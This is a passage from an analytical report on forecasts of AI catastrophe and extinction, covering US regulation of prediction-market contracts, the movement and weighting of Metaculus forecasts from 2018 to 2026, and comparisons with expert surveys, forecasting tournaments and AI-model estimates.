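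Polymarket does list contracts on the AI business. In November 2026, traders on its *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* market gave a 65.5% chance that the company would be worth $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion when it went public. They had traded $319,365 across seven valuation ranges. A month earlier, Polymarket traders gave a 6% chance that the "AI bubble" would burst by the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026).

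Exchanges rarely explain why they don't list a contract. The legal obstacles to an extinction contract are well documented because the American regulator has published its reasoning, but the commercial obstacles mostly have to be inferred.

### What American law allows

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American exchanges such as Kalshi under the Commodity Exchange Act. Since 2000, exchanges have been able to list a new contract without the agency's approval by certifying that it complies with the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*.

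In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC the power to block contracts that are contrary to the public interest and involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. The CFTC can add similar activities by rule but had added none by June 2026, according to its proposed rule changes, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Mass death is therefore not a category of its own. The Commodity Exchange Act's definition of a commodity doesn't rule out contracts on extinction either, because it excludes only onions and film box-office receipts.

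The CFTC's Rule 40.11, from 2011, was stricter than the statute. It barred exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" one of the five named activities. The law firm Cahill notes that the rule didn't define the activities or specifically require a judgment about the public interest. It adds that nearly every attempt to apply the rule led to a dispute. The CFTC maintains it always decided case by case, but a cautious exchange could easily have read the rule as a ban on any contract that mentioned war.

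The CFTC used this power to block election contracts in 2012 and 2023. Kalshi sued over the 2023 order and won in September 2024, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025. Exchanges will evidently go to court for a contract they expect to be popular, but none seems to have done so for a contract on mass death, which suggests that the law isn't the only obstacle.

The CFTC approved a new version of the rule on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the new version gives exchanges a 90-day review process and lets the agency block contracts in the same five categories. The June proposal contains the agency's detailed reasoning, but the final rule may differ from that proposal.

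#### Would AI extinction fall under the rule?

Under the CFTC's proposal, a contract involves war if an act of war decides whether it pays. A contract on a Russian missile strike on Kyiv would involve war. A contract on whether oil closes above $120 a barrel would not, because a published market price decides the outcome, even though a war could push that price up.

A contract involves war, terrorism or assassination if any of them could trigger the payout, even if other events could too. The CFTC's example is a contract on whether Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela is out of office by a certain date. Someone could assassinate him, so the contract would involve assassination unless its terms counted only other ways of leaving office, such as losing an election.

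Applied to AI, the test would probably give these results:

| The contract pays YES if | Does it involve a listed activity? |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by any route | Yes, because a war is one possible route |
| AI causes extinction, but not through war, terrorism, assassination or a crime | Probably not |
| Terrorists kill 10,000 people with an AI-designed virus | Yes |
| AI errors in cars and hospitals kill 10,000 people | Probably not, unless the errors count as crimes |
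| The US government bans an AI model after a deadly accident | No, because a lawful government decision decides the outcome |

An exchange could therefore try to draft a contract that avoids the rule, but the contract would then exclude some of the main ways AI might kill people. The exclusions might also fail, because the CFTC intended to interpret the rule's categories broadly. Its description of war includes violent activities by organised groups, and lawyers could argue about whether a large number of cooperating AI agents is such a group.

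The CFTC can prohibit a contract that involves war only if it also finds the contract contrary to the public interest. In June the agency considered this highly likely for all contracts on war, terrorism and assassination. Its general criteria are more flexible. Under them, a contract would have a stronger case if people could use it to insure themselves, if its price would inform economic decisions, or if a ban would push trading to less regulated foreign sites.

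An exchange could argue that the price of an extinction contract would inform decisions about AI. The CFTC has a broad view of what is informative, and suggested that even contracts on a basketball player's points could be used in commercial forecasts. But the CFTC would count it against a contract if the people with real insight couldn't legally trade, as with soldiers who know where an attack will take place. Employees of AI companies may be in a similar position if they have promised to keep safety problems confidential.

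The exchange could list the contract without permission one business day after certifying it. The CFTC would have ten days from the listing to open a review and 90 more to decide. It could ask the exchange to suspend trading in the meantime but couldn't force it to. An extinction contract could therefore trade for about three months before the CFTC closed everyone's positions. If the agency missed its deadline, trading could continue.

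Polymarket has a separate site for American traders, so US law is a weaker explanation for what is missing from its international site.

### Why an exchange would earn little from it

An exchange that charges fees on trades needs high trading volume. A 1% fee on the Anthropic market's entire volume would bring in about $3,200, which would pay for few hours of legal work in a contested review. For comparison, traders on CFTC-registered prediction markets exchanged more than $25 billion in 2025.

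Long contracts also tie up money that could generate more fees elsewhere. If an exchange requires full collateral, someone who buys YES at 1 cent and someone who buys NO at 99 cents together put up the dollar that one of them will receive. A contract that ends in January 2030 would tie up that dollar for about three years, when it could instead back about 160 weekly sports bets in a row, with a fee on each.

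The exchange could invest the dollar and keep the interest, which would come to about 13 cents at 4% a year. But the NO buyer would then give up nearly all of that interest for the chance to win 1 cent. If the exchange passed the interest on to traders, as Kalshi does, it would again depend on fees.

The gap between the YES and NO prices would put off other traders. In Polymarket's Anthropic market, a YES share on a valuation below $1.25 trillion cost 2.4 cents and a NO share cost 99.4 cents. If an extinction contract had the same prices, traders would have reason to buy NO only if they put the risk below 0.6%, and to buy YES only if they put it above 2.4%, even assuming they could collect the payout after extinction. The Metaculus forecasts of 1% and 2% fall between those thresholds, so a typical forecaster there would have no reason to trade.

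Businesses can buy contracts on tariffs or new laws to insure against a loss. Nobody can insure against extinction, because nobody would be alive to use the payout. The remaining buyers of YES would be speculators who hope to resell and people who want to make a point, and fewer people will spend dollars than mana to do that.

No exchange would survive extinction to settle the contract. The exchange wouldn't lose money, but it would be selling customers a YES share that could never pay out. The CFTC proposed to count potentially misleading terms against a contract, and promising a dollar for such a share might qualify as misleading.

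Polymarket listed a contract on the return of Jesus Christ even though it had some of the same drawbacks. That contract ended within a year, and an exchange could also offer a one-year contract on extinction. The commercial obstacles therefore explain the lack of contracts that run to 2100 much better than the lack of short ones.

### Objections to profiting from deaths

The CFTC objected in June that contracts on terrorism, assassination and war could reward people for causing harm. It also argued that anyone who learns of a plot should tell the authorities instead of trading on it, and that attackers could buy NO contracts to make their target look safe. Eight US senators, including Jeff Merkley, had asked the agency in April to ban contracts on war, terrorism, elections and sports.

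Insider trading has already brought the industry bad publicity. In April 2026 the CFTC charged a US service member with using confidential information about a military operation to trade contracts about Maduro, on a platform that had not registered with the agency. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, calls insider trading on sites like Polymarket rampant. Polymarket still had a section on Iran in November, so bad publicity had not driven it away from the subject of war. Bad publicity alone probably would not keep it from listing a contract on AI extinction either.

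The worry about sabotage is also weak for extinction itself, because the saboteur couldn't collect the payout. But someone could still profit by buying YES at 1 cent, staging a frightening accident and selling at 3 cents.

Pushing the price down would be even easier. An AI company that wanted to look safe before going public could buy a lot of NO. If humanity survived, the company would get its money back with a small profit, so it would lose only the use of that money until the contract settled. By law, exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and a thinly traded contract on extinction might fail that requirement whether or not it involved war.

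### A contract on 10,000 deaths

Exchanges have a better commercial case for listing a contract on a disaster that most people would survive, such as 10,000 deaths attributed to AI by January 2030. Winners could collect, and some businesses would have a reason to buy YES.

A life insurer that expects the disaster to cost it $50 million could buy 50 million YES shares at 5 cents each, for $2.5 million. Other traders would have to put up the remaining $47.5 million, about 150 times the volume of the Anthropic market. Even if they were certain of winning, they would earn only about 1.7% a year. To give them 5% a year, the insurer would have to pay about 14 cents a share, or $7 million in total, so the long wait would still be a serious obstacle.

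AI companies might want to buy YES too, because a disaster could bring expensive lawsuits. They would then be betting on an event they could cause, or could prevent by spending more on safety, so an exchange might have to exclude them.

The exchange would also need someone to decide which deaths AI had caused, which is difficult even for the single strike in Minab. The CFTC wants the criteria for settling such contracts to be clear, objective and publicly verifiable. One of its examples concerns a cyberattack that a named US agency attributes to a state-backed or political group. An exchange could name an agency in its contract on AI deaths, but no agency seems to publish a count of such deaths.

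The sabotage objection is much stronger here than for extinction, because a saboteur could live to collect. Someone who spent $10,000 on YES at 5 cents would receive $200,000 if the deaths occurred. The exchange could limit each person's stake. CFTC staff already require such limits at two small non-profit markets, the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt. PredictIt's permission also excludes questions involving war, terrorism or assassination. But a limit low enough to deter a saboteur would also make the contract useless to the insurer.

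The CFTC would probably be most willing to allow a contract on accidents. It distinguishes contracts on specific crimes from contracts on crime rates over a wide area and a long period, which can help insurers and don't reward anyone for a particular crime. A contract on total deaths from AI errors in cars and hospitals would be more like one on a crime rate, at least until the total approached 10,000 and a few more deaths could decide the outcome. But it would exclude wars and deliberately released pandemics, so people could learn little from its price about the disasters that worry them most.

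## How the forecasts moved from 2018 to 2026

No real-money exchange lists AI catastrophe, so the longest record of forecasts comes from Metaculus, which opened its Ragnarök questions in October 2018. The forecast probability of an AI catastrophe roughly doubled between June 2022 and September 2023. Since autumn 2024, forecasters have gradually lowered the probability that AI would be the cause if a catastrophe occurred, and have more than halved the probability that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. These declines are puzzling because AI improved quickly over the same period.

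The figures for the rise come from the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to accurate forecasters, and the figures for the decline come from the community prediction. The two shouldn't be joined into one series. The Metaculus Prediction for an AI catastrophe was 6.16% in September 2023, and a year later the community predictions implied 10.5%. Some or all of this apparent 70% increase could come from the change of method.

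### The rise in 2022 and 2023

The table compares the two full sets of Metaculus Predictions for events before 2100. The figures for other causes are simple sums.

| | 19 June 2022 | 24 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 3.06% | 6.16% |
| Catastrophe from all other causes | 6.63% | 6.54% |
| Near-extinction caused by AI | 1.56% | 3.39% |
| Near-extinction from all other causes | 0.31% | 0.27% |

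OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, as The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts, leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Both events fall between the two dates, so their effects can't be separated using the table. During the same months, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved to a date many years sooner, which suggests that forecasters were reacting to the technology at least as much as to the statement.

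The rise was specific to AI. The forecast for nuclear war rose from 1.87% to 2.86%, but the one for biotechnology fell from 2.21% to 1.52%, and the other causes as a group hardly changed. This makes it less likely that Metaculus merely adjusted its formula to push forecasts less strongly towards 0%, which should have raised most of the small probabilities together.

Forecasters raised their estimates of near-extinction from AI in this period mainly because they came to see an AI catastrophe as more likely. The implied chance that such a catastrophe would reach near-extinction rose only slightly, from 51% in 2022 to 55% in 2023.

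Figures from before June 2022 are scarce, and the numbers that people still quote are later than Besiroglu's 2019 update. The post with the two tables above includes some text that doesn't match them and is probably left over from an earlier version. This text ranks nuclear war and engineered pathogens as the most likely causes of a catastrophe, although AI comes first in both tables. It also gives a total risk of catastrophe of about 17%, while the tables add up to 9.7% and 12.7%. If the text is older, forecasters once ranked AI below nuclear war and biotechnology. An undated comment under the post gives a community prediction of 24% for a catastrophe from any cause, lower than any of the figures since 2024.

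### The decline since autumn 2024

The next table uses only community predictions, with the number of forecasters in brackets where known.

| Date | Catastrophe from any cause | AI's share | AI severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 36% | – | – |
| Autumn 2024 | 30% (347) | 35% (368) | 65–68% |
| December 2024 | – | – | 45% (241) |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 36.9% (380) | 50% |
| About March 2025 | – | 30% (384) | – |
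| August 2025 | 35% (398) | – | 22% |
| Autumn 2025 | 35% (413) | 27% (433) | 30% (304–309) |
| June 2026 | – | 25% (468) | 30% (329) |

Saved copies of Metaculus pages often have no date, but the number of forecasters on a question normally only goes up, so it shows the order of the copies. The copy with AI's share at 30% has 384 forecasters, so it must be newer than both the copy with 36.9% and 380 forecasters and the autumn 2024 copy with 35% and 368 forecasters.

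AI's share fell by ten percentage points in about 20 months. Most of the fall happened within a few weeks in early 2025, and the share has moved by only a few points since. The severity forecast fell further and has also levelled off. It was 30% with 309 forecasters in one copy of the Metaculus page, and still 30% with 329 forecasters in Metaculus's June 2026 listing.

Between autumn 2024 and the latest figures, the implied chance of an AI catastrophe fell from 10.5% to 8.8%, and that of near-extinction from AI fell from 7.1% to 2.6%. Most of the fall in near-extinction risk came from the lower severity forecast, since the change to 30% alone would have cut that risk to 3.2%. Taken literally, the figures also imply that the chance of an AI catastrophe short of near-extinction rose from 3.4% to 6.1%.

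The direct questions on extinction have moved up and down without a clear trend:

- Extinction from any cause by 2100 was 2% in March 2024, 1% in January 2025, 0.3% in July 2025 and 1% again that October.
- Extinction within five years of AGI was 1% in October 2024, 7% in early 2025, 2% in October 2025 and 1% in July 2026.

Manifold's prices for AI extinction by 2100 changed little, from 12–13% in early 2025 to 14% in Dillard's market in June 2026.

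### How a median can move when nobody changes their mind

Like withdrawals, reaffirmed forecasts can change the community prediction even when no one has changed their mind. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, a user reaffirms a forecast by entering the same value again, which makes it the newest forecast and gives it the most weight. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* presents one-click reaffirmation as a way to keep forecasts fresh.

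When five people have forecast on a question, Metaculus gives the newest forecast 32% of the total weight and the oldest 9%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Weight at the start | After A reaffirms | After B also reaffirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 9% | 32% | 25% |
| B | 15% | 14% | 9% | 32% |
| C | 30% | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| D | 50% | 25% | 19% | 14% |
| E | 60% | 32% | 25% | 19% |
| Community prediction | | 50% | 30% | 15% |

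The community prediction falls from 50% to 15%, although none of the five people has changed their mind. A reader who saw only the chart would probably think good news about AI that week had caused the drop.

On a question with hundreds of forecasters, one click matters much less, but a handful can still visibly move the median. Six people could have caused the largest single movement in the series, when AI's share fell from 36.9% to 30% in early 2025. The number of forecasters rose by only four during that fall, but the four newest forecasts out of 384 have about 10% of the weight. The lower quartile before the fall was 15%. If forecasts were spread evenly between that and the median, four low forecasts from newcomers would bring the median down to about 32%, and two more from people updating or reaffirming would bring it to about 30%.

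The severity forecast is even easier to move because opinions are divided. In early 2025, when the median was 50%, a quarter of the weight was below 15% and another quarter was above 87.5%. With so few forecasts in the middle, a small shift in weight moves the median a long way. On a question with about 240 forecasters, roughly eight new low forecasts would lower the median from 68% to 50%.

### Why did AI's share fall while AI improved?

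#### Other risks may have risen

AI's share of the total risk falls when other risks rise, even if AI is as dangerous as before. The forecast of a catastrophe from any cause on Tamay's question was 30% in autumn 2024 and 35% in a copy of the page from autumn 2025. If the risk from AI had stayed at 10.5%, AI's share would have fallen from 35% to 30%. It actually fell to 27%, so a rise in other risks could account for five of the eight points.

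This explanation depends heavily on the starting date. The forecast for any catastrophe was already 36% in March 2024, so the later rise may only have reversed a temporary dip. The two questions also have different forecasters, so it would be a coincidence if the same people had raised one forecast and lowered the other in exactly the right proportion.

#### Some of the dangerous years have passed

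Each year without a catastrophe slightly lowers the chance of one before 2100. The effect is larger for AI than for other causes, because forecasters expect an AI catastrophe to come fairly soon if it comes at all. In December 2024, 161 forecasters on Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) gave a median date of June 2036 and a 25% chance that the catastrophe would happen by July 2029, assuming one happens this century.

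If that 25% is spread evenly, about 8% of the danger from AI had passed by June 2026, compared with about 2% of the danger from causes spread evenly over the century. A forecaster who started at 35% and changed nothing else should have lowered AI's share to 33.6%. The passage of time therefore explains a little over one point of the ten-point fall.

#### New evidence about AI

Faster progress would normally be a reason to raise the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe about five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. But people can also learn that capable systems are safer than they expected. Some forecasters may have been reassured that hundreds of millions of people used chatbots in these years without anything close to a catastrophe.

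The forecasts partly support this idea. If people became less afraid of an AI takeover, both AI's share and the severity forecast should fall, and both did. If people instead came to expect AI to be involved in more wars and pandemics, the severity forecast would also fall, but AI's share should have risen.

Other forecasts don't fit as well. On the Metaculus question about existential risk and the arrival date of AGI, the forecast risk if AGI arrives in the late 2020s was 50% in both early 2025 and October 2025. The forecast risk if it arrives after 2060 rose from 8% to 15% over the same period. Those forecasters had evidently not become less worried about AI in general.

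#### Different people are forecasting

In early 2025, Metaculus grew faster than ever. Metaculus (2025) reported more than 3,000 forecasters in one annual contest, double the previous year's number, and more than 17,000 registrations for another with the investment firm Bridgewater. Newcomers who sign up to forecast elections and markets may well worry less about AI than the site's early users did.

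But very few of them answered the question on AI's share, which gained 100 forecasters between autumn 2024 and June 2026, or about five a month. Even so, if nobody withdrew a forecast, the weighting gave forecasts made after autumn 2024 at least 92% of the total weight in June 2026, and those made after October 2025 at least 58%. The 35% and the 25% therefore come largely from two different sets of forecasts, some of which may be by the same people.

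This shows that the newcomers' opinions could easily have produced the fall, not that the newcomers were more optimistic. AI forecasting bots are an unlikely cause because Metaculus excludes them from the community prediction by default.

#### Old forecasts

Old forecasts that people never updated can't explain the decline. On a question with 468 forecasters, the older half of the forecasts has only about 0.1% of the weight. If many people who forecast in 2018 have since changed their minds, updating their forecasts would barely change the displayed number unless enough of them did so to dominate the recent forecasts.

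Automatic withdrawal can't have had much effect either. The default limit is slightly more than eight years, so the earliest forecasts of AI's share, made in October 2018, would expire in late November 2026, after the dates of all the figures in the table. Even then, they would expire only if the rule applies to forecasts made before it was introduced.

#### Changes to the site

Metaculus rebuilt its website in late 2024, and the severity forecast fell from 68% to 45% at about the same time. An error in moving old forecasts to the new system, or a small change in how it combined them, could have caused a sudden drop.

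The evidence for this is weak. AI's share and the forecast for any catastrophe both rose slightly over the same months. The severity forecast for biological catastrophes was 8% before the change and 7% in September 2026. However, a change in weighting would affect a question most when its recent and earlier forecasters disagree, so it might have moved the AI severity forecast but not the others.

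The lowest severity figure, the 22% recorded in August 2025, may date from somewhat earlier. It comes from a list of related questions next to Tamay's question, not from the severity question's own page, and such lists may update late. The forecast would still have fallen to 22% after the 50% of early 2025 and before the 30% of that autumn.

Changes in who forecasts and the small number of active users seem most likely to explain most of the fall in AI's share. The fall is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. It is more plausible that forecasters changed their minds about severity, since that forecast fell much further and stayed low for about a year while more people joined. The doubling in 2022 and 2023 is easier to attribute to news about AI, because forecasts for the other causes stayed flat while the forecast dates for AGI moved earlier.

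### The public debate of September 2026

The latest forecasts for AI's share and severity are from June 2026, so they predate the argument about extinction that broke out that September. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, it started when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a resignation post. The post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon and put the risk of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

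Researchers had given estimates like this for years, so regular Metaculus users probably learned little from the debate. They had more reason to react to the technical progress behind it. Axios describes large advances within a year in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and use in speeding up AI research.

The debate could still change the community prediction a lot by attracting new forecasters. Suppose 20 readers of the news joined the question on AI's share after June, each forecasting 70%, and nobody else changed their forecast. The newcomers would make up 4% of the forecasters but have 38% of the weight. If the earlier forecasts were spread as they had been in March 2025, the community prediction would jump from 25% to nearly 70%. Readers would therefore need to check how many new forecasters had joined before treating a sharp rise in late 2026 as a reaction to evidence.

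### Data that could identify the cause

Metaculus's public data would answer part of the question. christian's *Updates to Metaculus API* explains how programmers could get a question's recency-weighted prediction, number of forecasters and total number of forecasts from the rebuilt site. Comparing the last two helps distinguish newcomers from people who update. If a question gains 35 forecasters and 60 forecasts between two dates, newcomers made at least 35 of those forecasts, so at most 25 were updates by earlier users.

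These totals don't show whether the updates were higher, lower or unchanged. For that, researchers would need each person's history of forecasts, with names removed. The explanations would then leave different traces:

| Explanation | What the individual histories would show |
|---|---|
| New evidence | People who forecast at both dates lowered their own forecasts |
| Different people | Those people stayed put, and newcomers gave lower forecasts |
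| Reaffirmed forecasts | The weighted median fell, but an unweighted median of the same forecasts did not |
| A few active users | The median fell in sudden steps, each after a handful of forecasts |
| Changes to the site | The median jumped on the day of a software change, without new forecasts |
| Other risks rising | People who answered both questions raised their forecast for any catastrophe and kept their own figure for AI steady |

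The most useful calculation would compare the autumn 2024 and June 2026 medians for people who forecast AI's share at both times, with each person weighted equally. If their median stayed near 35%, the decline came from newcomers and weighting. If it fell to 25%, they had changed their minds, and their comments from those months might explain why.

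## How crowd forecasts compare with expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus or trade on Manifold, so the figures depend on who takes part. Researchers have also asked groups they chose about AI catastrophe, including AI experts, superforecasters, leaders in AI safety and, recently, AI models. People often quote these answers next to the platforms' figures, although few of the questions match. Where the AI questions do match, Metaculus's forecasts fall between those of the superforecasters and the AI experts in a 2022 tournament, and are somewhat higher than those of a newer expert panel.

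### A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

The newer panel is the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a series of monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. In the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave AI a 0.3% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

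LEAP uses the word "expert" broadly. Its *Wave 2* (2025), from the previous summer, had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. If the ninth survey had a similar mix, fewer than a quarter of its experts were computer scientists.

The institute also asked for forecasts under a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table also includes forecasts the institute obtained from four AI models that September.

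| Chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The overall forecasts are closer to those for the slow scenario. If these were the only two scenarios, and the medians could be treated as one person's beliefs, the 2050 figures would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress and the 2100 figures about 38%. Someone who accepts the median expert's view of the danger but thinks rapid progress is more likely than that should put the risk above the headline 5%, though only at 10% even if they were certain of rapid progress.

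The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey gives no superforecaster figure for a catastrophe of this size, but it does give one for a much smaller event, AI killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance of this at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%, so superforecasters evidently don't dismiss the idea that AI will do serious harm.

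#### How the AI models made their forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) used four models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute chose the models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and took no more than one from each model family. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The institute repeats this weekly and publishes the median.

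For 2050, the four forecasts of 10 September ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Their median, the average of the middle two, was 6%, so both of those must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5 was therefore an outlier. If the institute replaced one of the middle two models with one that agreed with Opus 5, the median would fall to between 3% and 4.5%, and readers could mistake the change of models for a change in the risk.

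The models also give a higher probability of catastrophe if AI improves faster. Their median forecast for the top score on the Epoch index in March 2027 was 176. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that when each model instead assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42. That would raise the 0.47% to about 0.67%.

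These forecasts are about three times as high as the expert panel's for 2050 and two and a half times as high for 2100. But they are hardly an independent check on human opinion, because a model that searches the web for evidence on AI risk will probably find the panel's results, older surveys and Metaculus forecasts.

#### Where Metaculus differs from the panel

The Metaculus figure for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 8.8%, less than twice the panel's 5%. Wording is unlikely to explain the gap, because the panel's question, read literally, counts some disasters that are too small for Metaculus, which should make the panel's figure higher.

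The forecasts differ much more on other dangers than on AI. The probability given for a catastrophe from any cause is 35% on Metaculus, 19% from the four AI models and 10% from the expert panel. Subtracting the AI figures leaves about 26 points for everything else on Metaculus, 7 for the models and 5 for the panel, though these are approximate because medians don't subtract exactly. The Metaculus estimate is nearly twice the panel's for AI and about five times the panel's for everything else.

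They also expect any AI catastrophe to come much sooner than the panel does. Their December 2024 forecasts of its date imply that about 18% of the risk remaining in June 2026 falls before July 2029. Applied to the 8.8%, that gives a 1.6% chance of an AI catastrophe before July 2029, about five times the panel's 0.3% by 2030. On the panel's figures, 60% of this century's risk comes after 2050. The two groups therefore look fairly close on the risk by 2100 even though they differ widely on the risk by 2030.

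### Extinction

For extinction, the best comparison is still the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the tournament brought together experts in fields relevant to existential risk and superforecasters with a record of accuracy over short periods. The 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters, worked through four stages, revising their forecasts as they discussed them in teams. The organisers gave prizes for good written rationales and used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions.

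The next table puts the tournament's medians beside other forecasts of the same or nearly the same events. All are for 2100.

| Group | Date | AI catastrophe | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | 12% | 3% | 6% |
| Metaculus | October 2025 to June 2026 | 8.8% | 2% | 1% |
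| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | 5% | – | – |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | 12.3% | – | – |
| Manifold (Dillard's market) | June 2026 | – | 14% | – |

The experts' figures in the two AI columns come only from AI specialists. Dillard's market requires AI to wipe out humanity, which is slightly stricter than a threshold of fewer than 5,000 survivors. The figures for any cause come from the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger says the experts' 6% is roughly in line with earlier academic work, but nobody had asked superforecasters before.

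All three groups with figures in both AI columns have similar views on how bad an AI catastrophe would be. Dividing the second column of forecasts by the first gives the chance that a catastrophe would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, which is 18% for superforecasters, 25% for experts and 23% for Metaculus. These are only ratios of medians, but they suggest that the groups disagree mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

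Metaculus forecasters give the same probability of extinction from any cause as the superforecasters do. Their probability of AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people is five times the superforecasters' and close to the experts'. The most likely reason is that different people answer the two questions. Those who seek out a question about AI killing nearly everyone probably resemble AI specialists more than the average Metaculus user does.

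Manifold's 14% is far above the other figures in its column, partly because it is closer to a mean than a median. Its traders may be no more worried on average than the people who answered the Metaculus question, whose mean forecast was 19.1%.

The table's expert figures for an AI catastrophe, 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026, come from groups too different to show whether experts have become less worried. The tournament recruited people who specialised in risks from AI and other sources, while the panel includes many economists and policy researchers who may never have worked on the subject. The superforecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For 2030, their final forecasts were 0.01% for an AI catastrophe by that year and one in a million for extinction from AI, the latter a thousandth of the lowest forecast Metaculus accepts.

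Individual forecasts varied enormously around the medians. Excluding seven participants who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

### Questions that include disempowerment

The best-known survey figure, a 5% risk from AI, comes from a different question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer among the 1,321 people who received it was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

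This question is a poor match for any platform question on extinction for three reasons. It has no deadline, so a catastrophe in 2500 would count. It also covers disempowerment, which might kill nobody, and it doesn't define "severe". The first two differences should make the answer higher than a forecast of extinction by 2100. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that presented the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out disempowerment.

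These are also the latest published answers to it. Grace, who leads the survey at the research group AI Impacts, ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 her *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* still described the results as coming soon. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But that is a policy preference, which someone could hold whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

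The highest widely quoted survey figure comes from 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. In February 2026, their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. Unlike the researchers' question, this one has a deadline, but it isn't restricted to AI, so extinction caused by nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would count.

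The attendees also read "disempowerment" in different ways. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. If all of the 25% came from AI takeovers, and a quarter of takeovers led to extinction (one AI safety researcher's guess), the chance of extinction from AI would be roughly 6%, twice the tournament experts' figure and three times that of Metaculus.

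The closest Metaculus equivalent to the AI safety leaders' 25% is the total from its forecasts of existential risk for different AGI arrival dates, which was about 30% in October 2025. Both figures include outcomes in which some people survive, so the two groups roughly agree about a similar event. Metaculus's forecasts of 1% or 2% are lower than the leaders' 25% mostly because they cover a different event.

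#### The same question, put to AI models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question the researchers had answered. He asked it five times at every reasoning setting, without giving the models web access. The models' median answer was 10%, twice the researchers' median, but the two groups differed more in spread. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of researchers.

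The typical model's estimate rose with the model's price, from 7.0% at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest. This fits the dashboard's 12.3%, which comes from some of the most capable models, though the two figures concern different events. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates.

Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and they have probably all learned from much the same published estimates. The narrow spread is therefore not evidence that the answer is well founded. Averaging many people's writings could produce 241 similar answers even if those people disagreed completely.

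### What the two sides disagree about

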